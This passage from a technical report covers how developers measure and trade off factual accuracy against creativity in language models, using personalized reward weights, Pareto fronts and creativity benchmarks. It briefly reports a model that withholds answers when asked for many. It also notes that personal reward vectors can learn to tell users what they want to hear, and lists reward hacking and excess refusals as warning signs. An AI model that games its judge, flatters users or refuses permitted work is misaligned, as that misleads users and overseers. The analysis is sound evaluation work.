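No suitable training data existed, so Gong, Chen and colleagues built their own from biographies of 500 people. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote each biography, and GPT-4 split it into single facts. Mistral then classified each fact as true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence score. As long as the share of facts that agreed with Wikipedia was below the target $c$, the program removed the fact with the lowest confidence score. GPT-4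 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible. Repeating this for ten values of $c$, from 10% to 100%, produced up to ten versions of each biography and a total of 3,302 training examples.

Suppose a biography of Lovelace contains ten facts, three of them wrong. When the facts are ranked by the model's confidence, lowest first, the wrong ones are first, second and sixth. Removing the first two facts leaves seven correct out of eight, or 87.5%, which is enough for $c = 0.8$. To reach $c = 0.9$, the program has to remove everything up to and including the sixth fact, which also removes three true facts and leaves only four. An error to which the model assigns high confidence can therefore force the program to remove several true facts.

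Gong, Chen and colleagues then trained Mistral on these examples, with the level stated in the prompt. They tested it on 183 other people and counted how many biographies reached the requested level:

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level stated | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Level stated, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Level stated, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

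At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs contained only verified facts, while none of the untrained model's did. This is a real improvement, but more than three quarters of the biographies still had at least one fact that failed the check. The gain at 80% is small enough to be due to chance, given so few test cases.

A user who wants 80% or 90% accuracy has a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%, because a biography with no errors meets the lower levels too. Asking for 100% gives less detail, though, since a biography can meet that level with very few facts. At similar levels of accuracy, the trained model gave slightly more facts than the untrained one.

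The method needs no judgment of originality, and Gong, Chen and colleagues tested it only on English biographies with one fairly small model. It gives the teacher a setting with a clear meaning, but for now the number is a target that the model's output may not match.

### Inferring the weights from choices

Many users can't say how much originality is worth, but they can choose between two pages. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use these choices to fit a small vector for each user $h$:

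$$r_h(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_h^\top\, \boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ is a set of features shared by all users, and $\mathbf{w}_h$ is how much user $h$ likes or dislikes each one. During training, the model learns the features and the raters' vectors together from comparisons labeled with anonymous rater numbers. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only $\mathbf{w}_h$, which is ordinary logistic regression and takes few examples.

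Suppose a newcomer judges responses on the two features from the Lovelace case and is equally likely to have the teacher's weights or the editor's. If the newcomer chooses the story over the biography, the probability that they have the editor's weights rises to 77%. After three such choices it is 97%. Some comparisons are much less informative. Suppose a biography built around the silk loom scores 2 on both features. The teacher would choose it over the story 83% of the time and the editor 60% of the time, so if the newcomer chooses it, the probability that they have the teacher's weights rises only from 50% to 58%. A developer who can ask a newcomer only a few questions should pick pairs on which known users disagree.

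Barreto and colleagues tested their model mainly on synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 simple properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in the prompt, did no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model for each user didn't help either, which suggests that pooled training discards features needed to tell users apart. But the synthetic users had unusually sharp and consistent tastes. When Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but its advantage was less uniform.

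They also proved a bound on how far the error measured in training can be from the error on the whole population. With $m$ raters who each label $n$ pairs, its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}/n + V_{\text{between}}}{m}}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in loss for a single rater and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between raters. More labels per rater reduce only the first of these. If the two are equal, 10,000 labels from 1,000 raters give a bound about a third as large as the same number from 100 raters. Taken literally, the formula recommends one label per rater, but a single choice says almost nothing about that rater's own vector. A developer therefore needs many raters and at least a few labels from each.

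LoRe, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), has nearly the same structure, except that a user's weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The main alternative, introduced by Poddar, Wan and colleagues in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), replaces the weights with a latent variable, a vector $z$ with no fixed meaning. An encoder network reads several pairs labelled by one user and, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes it, combines them into a mean and a variance for $z$. The variance represents uncertainty about the user. The reward model then scores an answer as $r(x,y,z)$, which can represent tastes that aren't weighted sums, but a developer can't look at $z$ and see how much a user cares about accuracy.

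Either kind of vector can steer a policy. Barreto and colleagues had two models write up to 40 answers to each prompt and used the fitted reward to choose among them. The chosen answers beat the pooled model's choices more often as the number of candidates grew. This method doesn't require retraining the policy, but it takes more compute per answer. Bose and colleagues point out that inferred weights can instead go into a policy that accepts stated weights, so the editor benefits from the weights without having to set them. With a latent variable, the policy trains on many values of $z$ and then uses the one inferred for the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also does this, and contrasts it with adding a description of the user to the prompt of an unchanged policy.

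### Few labels and wrong guesses

Real users leave few labels. Bose and colleagues divided 1,286 participants from the PRISM dataset into known users and newcomers, with an average of fewer than four training comparisons each. They also used Reddit summaries, for which each newcomer supplied 50 comparisons. The table shows how often each model predicted a user's other choices:

| Reward model | PRISM, known users | PRISM, newcomers | Reddit, newcomers |
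|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Latent variable | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

For new users, the latent-variable model did worse than the pooled model, so inaccurate personalization can be worse than none. Bose and colleagues found that the model's latent vectors hardly changed as new users supplied more comparisons. They tested their own version of this rival method, but the result is consistent with a general problem. An encoder has to identify a new kind of user from a few examples, whereas LoRe refits the weights directly.

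LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large for so few labels, especially since its lead on Reddit was only 2.4 points with 50 labels per newcomer. Some of the gain may come from better shared features rather than personal weights. Developers can measure how much by giving every newcomer the same average weights, and they should include that comparison in any test of personalization.

Even a correct model of the two users will often misjudge a newcomer. In the Lovelace case, an editor picks the biography 23% of the time, so after three such comparisons there is a 14% chance that the editor has picked it at least twice and seems to have the teacher's weights. The system then sends plain biographies to someone who wants stories. If it learns only from choices among its own answers, it may never show the editor a story that would correct the mistake. It is safer to start newcomers at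 the average weights, move away from them gradually, and keep offering some varied answers. It would also help to let users see and change their inferred weights, which is easier with named features than with a latent variable.

### When a user's taste conflicts with the truth

A user's choices can also teach the model to tell them what they want to hear. Suppose someone believes that Lovelace built a working computer and always picks pages that say so. If the model's only features are factuality and originality, a low or even negative weight on factuality fits these choices best. That weight applies to every subject, so one mistaken belief about Lovelace could make the user's medical answers less accurate. Pooled preferences already have this problem, as Williams's experiment showed, but a personal vector can fit each user's bias more closely.

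A low inferred weight on factuality may not reflect what the user values. Someone who can't tell which of two biographies contains the errors will choose by style, and their choices will look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about errors. Nearly everyone in the PRISM survey rated factuality as important. Inferred weights depend on how well a user notices errors as well as how much they care about them, so the users who notice the fewest errors would get the least accurate answers.

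This is the best argument for a factual floor that no user can lower. Users could still choose the weights on originality, detail and tone, but the policy would have to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}_h^\top \boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,y) \ge b \;\text{ for every answer}$$

where $f$ is factual precision and $b$ is the same for all users. A minimum weight on factuality wouldn't be enough, since originality could still outweigh errors. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding factuality to the learned features as a measure everyone agrees on, which would at least make it visible. They didn't propose or test a floor. A floor would also protect people other than the user, such as pupils who receive a page that their teacher didn't check.

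The obvious objection to a factuality floor is that it excludes fiction. The story about Lovelace scores 0 for factuality, so with a floor of 1 the editor gets the biography instead, which they would choose only 23% of the time. The same rule would block satire and alternative history. Gong, Chen and colleagues also name brainstorming and tutoring as uses in which people may accept some factual risk for richer content. That is fair for brainstorming, where the user expects to discard most of the ideas, but much less convincing for tutoring, because a student is unlikely to notice mistakes.

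A strict floor can also exclude accurate answers, because fact checkers make mistakes. Suppose a page makes 40 true claims and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If 95% of the claims must pass, the page fails about a third of the time. Pages built on little-known facts would probably fail most often. A somewhat lower floor, or a second check of rejected claims, would exclude fewer accurate pages.

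As with historical fiction, most of the conflict disappears if the factuality floor covers only what a text presents as fact. Users can then choose the kind of text they want without lowering the standard for its factual claims. Texts that someone can easily pass off as fact, such as a fictional news report about a real drug, are harder to handle. Calling the request fiction shouldn't be enough to exempt such a text, because its readers may never see the request. The floor should apply unless the text itself makes clear that it is invented.

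## Measuring the trade-off

To learn whether training on both rewards produced better combinations of accuracy and originality, a developer has to measure both qualities at several settings of the starting model and the trained one. Comparing them at a single setting isn't enough. If the biographies now contain fewer errors but the stories are duller, a different prompt or a lower temperature might have had the same effect on the starting model.

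### Drawing the front

When comparing results, the developer varies only the model and the reward weights, and keeps the prompts, system instructions, temperature, top-p, length limit and number of answers per prompt the same. Studies differ in these settings even when they use the same test. For the Divergent Association Task (DAT), *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses a temperature of 0.75, while *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* uses 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so their scores are not directly comparable.

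The developer then runs the same prompts at perhaps five weights on factuality, from 0 to 1. A claim checker scores the biographies, readers score the stories, and answers that call for both qualities, such as popular science articles, get both scores. Since claim checkers reject many true claims, someone should also check a sample by hand at each weight. Each weight gives one point on a plot of factuality against creativity, and the points that no other point dominates form the measured front. The developer should plot variety separately, using several answers to each prompt.

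The plot should show measured scores because the weights can predict them poorly. For example, He and colleagues trained policies for a simple game in which a fisherman earns one reward for fish and another for wood. They used nine weighted sums of the two rewards, but one reward dominated the results, and the balance did not shift with the weights.

An evaluation needs to measure the starting model at several points on the trade-off, using prompts that ask for accuracy or originality and more than one temperature. It also needs to report results separately for each user group, at the setting its members would get. If the system infers users' weights from their choices, the test has to use the inferred weights, even when they are wrong.

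A developer who buys access to a finished model can't vary its reward weights and has to rely partly on the system card, a company's report on its tests of a new model. A system card helps measure this trade-off only if it includes factuality and creative writing results for the same version under the same settings, preferably alongside the previous version's results.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume turns a front into one number. With two targets, it is the area of the region in which every point is matched or beaten on both targets by some model on the front, measured from a chosen reference point. For the earlier models A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.55, 0.5) and C (0.3, 0.9), with the origin as the reference point, it is

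$$0.3 \times 0.9 + (0.55-0.3) \times 0.5 + (0.9-0.55) \times 0.2 = 0.465$$

Without B, the area would be 0.39. Hypervolume therefore gives credit for a balanced model that no weighted sum selects.

But hypervolume doesn't depend on which settings people use. Suppose more training raises C's creativity to 1.0 and lowers B's scores to (0.5, 0.45). The table shows the effect on hypervolume and on three groups of users. Teachers use A and put a weight of 0.8 on factuality, editors use C and put a weight of 0.8 on creativity, and popular science writers use B and judge it by the lower of its two scores.

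| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.465 | 0.470 |
| Hypervolume from (0.2, 0.1) | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| Teachers' score | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Editors' score | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Popular science writers' score | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Hypervolume rises when measured from the origin. If none of the product's users are editors, that gain comes entirely from a setting nobody uses, and the only effect on users is that writers are worse off. Moving the reference point reverses the result, so the developer should choose it before seeing the results.

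A comparison with the starting model can mislead in the same way. If the starting model scores (0.6, 0.55), its hypervolume is only 0.33, but it beats B on both targets, so anyone who wants a balance would be better off with the starting model.

Testing more settings can raise hypervolume but never lower it, so a fair comparison needs the same number of settings for both models. Random errors in the scores also tend to inflate hypervolume, because scores that are too high push the front outward, while those that are too low may drop off it. To avoid this, the developer can pick the settings with one set of prompts and measure them with another.

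### What creativity tests miss

The quickest way to fill in the creativity axis is an automatic test, but each of the common ones measures only part of creativity.

The DAT asks for ten unrelated nouns. A program represents each word as a vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and averages the distances between all pairs, usually for the first seven valid words:

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\big)$$

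Semantic distance tests can be scored without a judge, but a high score doesn't require creativity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports an average score of 94.1 for a simple program that works directly with the distances, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used a different way of turning words into vectors and found that no family of models beat nouns drawn at random from a dictionary.

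The DAT still has some value, since its scores correlated with three creative writing benchmarks at 0.49 to 0.76, and at 0.39 to 0.68 after adjusting for general ability. However, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* found that neither the DAT nor any similar test predicted how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score but used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In five other models, instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97, a loss of variety that a developer tracking only the DAT would have mistaken for progress.

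Nakajima and colleagues propose a version in which the words must also relate to a cue. A model's words must be more relevant to the cue than randomly drawn words, and its score is then the average distance between its words. Every model passed this relevance check, and smaller models with less relevant words generally ranked higher. Nakajima and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting relevance against novelty, with random words and the most common associations as baselines.

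The Alternative Uses Task, which asks for uses of a common object, no longer distinguishes between some models. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) scored originality by how far the uses were in meaning from the object. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.81 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.80. One list of uses for a book scored 0.83 even though it began with reading, doorstop and paperweight. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge the uses for creativity and coherence, so results reported for the same task may measure different things. Even in people, scores on this task correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievement.

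*CS4* (2024) is designed to detect models that reuse good stories from their training data. An existing story is less likely to meet all of a prompt's requirements as their number grows, so the benchmark measures how much performance falls as the number rises to 39. The quality score multiplies coherence by the share of requirements met. A story with a coherence of 4 out of 5 that meets 30 of 39 requirements gets $0.8 \times 0.77 = 0.62$. But Banerjee and colleagues explain that GPT-4 writes the first version of each story and the tested model only revises it. CS4 therefore tests how well models revise under constraints more than how well they invent plots.

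NeoCoder, from *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024), does something similar for programming by banning up to five techniques per problem. A program that fails every test can still get full marks for divergence, because only the convergent score requires working code. The benchmark also has only about 30 human solutions per problem, and a well-known technique counts as new if none of them uses it.

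The Creativity Index measures originality of wording. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that calculates the share of a text's words that aren't part of any sequence of at least $L$ words shared with a collection of web text, then adds up these shares for several values of $L$. A story in which Lovelace frees the wheel with a hairpin would score well if its sentences were new, even if its plot were familiar.

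### Counting different answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measure variety by sampling ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. The benchmark reports the number of different answers and a utility score that also includes quality:

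$$U = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, q_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_i p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. Ten different stories with a quality of 8 score 8.0, while ten versions of one story with the same quality score 1.8.

In early 2025, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten. A Llama model with a billion parameters gave 6.7, but many of its answers were poor, so its utility was 2.8, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o. A developer should therefore look at both the number of different answers and their utility.

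The benchmark uses a classifier to decide which answers are equivalent, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. If it wrongly separates a fifth of equivalent pairs, ten retellings of one plot will count as about two different stories on average, so small differences between repetitive models mean little. A general reward model scores quality, but such models are often close to chance at choosing between two competent stories. The benchmark also has no separate fact check. One of its prompts asks for a capital city in Africa, and a wrong city counts as a new answer unless it repeats an earlier one, so only the reward model can lower its score for being wrong.

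### Scoring both targets on the same output

CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions by Wadhwa and colleagues, scores accuracy and creativity on the same answer. For each question, a model is asked to find as many ways as possible to connect two things through a chain of facts. Testing accuracy on biographies and creativity on stories can't show whether the two conflict within an answer.

Suppose the question asks how Ada Lovelace is connected to the author of *Frankenstein*, and a model gives three chains:

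| Chain | Specificity | True links |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace was Byron's daughter; Byron hosted Mary Shelley; Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Mary Somerville taught Lovelace; Somerville was Shelley's sister; Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Lovelace was born in London; so was Shelley; Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | 1 | 3 of 3 |

Specificity depends on how many people or things could take part in a link. If there are ten or fewer, the link scores 5, and if there are 5,000 or more, as with being born in London, it scores 1. A chain gets the score of its weakest link. The factuality-adjusted utility of a set of chains is

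$$S(t) = \sum_{i} \gamma^{\,i-1}\; \mathbb{1}[f(u_i) > t]\; q(u_i)\; \min_{j<i} d(u_i, u_j)$$

where $q$ is a chain's specificity, $f$ is the share of its links that are true, $t$ is the factual threshold, and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two chains, from 0 to 1. The first chain has a distance of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each further chain counts 10% less than the one before, and the program orders the chains to make the total as high as it can.

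If the three chains are each at a distance of 1 from the others, then at $t = 0.5$ the utility is $4 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.81 \times 1 = 8.41$. At $t = 0.7$ the chain with the invented sister is excluded, and the utility falls to $4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 4.90$. Real models also lost the most utility between these two thresholds, because many chains have only two or three links and a single error excludes them.

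The table compares utility without a factual threshold and utility when every link has to be true, both with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Model | No threshold | Every link true | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.30 | 13.41 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.70 | 10.41 | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.92 | 9.05 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.26 | 12.09 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.12 | 10.01 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.89 | 8.73 | 63% |

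GPT-5.4 ranks below Gemini 3 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, when errors don't matter, but above both when they do. Someone who is brainstorming and will check every idea could reasonably prefer Gemini 3 Pro, while a teacher preparing a handout should prefer GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first without a threshold, but GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher when every link has to be true. Wadhwa and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times to test the strict scores without the 10% discount, and the gap between these two models could be due to chance. Developers can use the same check to compare two versions of their own model.

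The judge that decides which links are true makes mistakes, and one mistake can remove a whole chain. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that nearly half of the links the judge had rejected were true. The sample was probably harder than average, since the judge rejected 23% of its true links but only 14% of all GPT-5's links, true or false. Such errors should affect long chains most. GPT-5.4 still kept more of its utility than gpt-oss-120b, even though its chains were longer (4.1 links on average, against about 3.0), so its advantage in accuracy is probably real. The judge was also gpt-oss-120b, which if anything should have favoured its own answers.

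Scoring specificity, truth and distance separately gave more consistent results than asking a language model for one creativity rating. When three judges scored the same answers, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76 with separate scores and 0.31 with a single rating. The combined score correlated at 0.55 with people's creativity ratings, which is respectable for such a subjective quality.

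A low score on CREATE can also reflect caution. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's result partly to its tendency to withhold answers that might be wrong, even though the prompt asked for as many as possible. The number of requests also affects the score. Asking GPT-5-mini a second time for different connections raised its strict utility from 8.5 to 14.2, so comparisons between a trained model and its starting model should use the same number of requests for both.

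CREATE tests whether a model can find unusual connections between known facts, which is closer to planning a popular science article than to writing fiction. Wadhwa and colleagues used it to compare finished models, but a developer could also run it on a model trained at each reward weight and plot utility against the threshold $t$ for each one. If a higher weight on creativity raises utility at $t = 0$ but lowers it when every link has to be true, the extra ideas are mostly false.

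### Testing the reward models

The developer can also test the reward models before training, which takes far fewer resources than finding their faults in a finished policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The factuality category has 475 prompts. Some of its wrong answers come from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models judged each answer's accuracy, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if the two agreed. An answer can therefore still be labeled correct if it contains an error that both models tend to miss.

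The Ties category, which is relevant to variety, has 102 prompts with several valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every valid answer above every invalid one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the valid answers. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.0 and the invalid answer "brown" 1.5. The order is right, but the valid answers differ by 1.0 and the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would increase the probability of "red" relative to "green" by a factor of 22,000 over the starting model.

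Being good at one of these categories doesn't guarantee being good at the other:

| Reward model or judge | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72B | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 4B | 77.4 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.9 |

Some later studies leave out the Ties category. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does so because its judges have to choose a single best answer, and its averages therefore don't measure this problem. None of the six categories tests originality either, so a developer still needs story comparisons such as those in LitBench.

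Benchmark scores are also better predictors of performance in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when they were trained from a different starting model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training.

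### Warning signs

Some failures leave the main scores looking good, so the developer should check for them at every weight:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | The model drops facts to avoid errors | Relevant supported claims per answer, not only precision |
| More refusals | The reward for abstaining is too generous | Correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions |
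| Higher scores from the training judge only | Reward hacking | A judge from another model family, and blind comparisons by readers |
| The same plot in every story | The reward has no term for variety | Ten stories for one prompt, read side by side |

A shorter answer isn't always worse. The all-or-nothing factuality reward shortened biographies mainly by removing errors, while FAITH's biographies were three words long and had the highest precision in its comparison. Telling these cases apart requires counting the correct claims. Refusals can also make an accuracy score misleading if it leaves out declined questions, as it did for KnowRL.

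If the training judge's score keeps rising while readers' preferences stay flat, the developer should return to an earlier version of the policy. Readers can easily miss repeated plots when each sees only one story per prompt. To check for repetition, one person can read ten stories written for the same prompt and summarize each in a sentence, leaving out names and settings. If seven of the summaries are "a woman mends a machine during a storm", the ten stories have at most four different plots.
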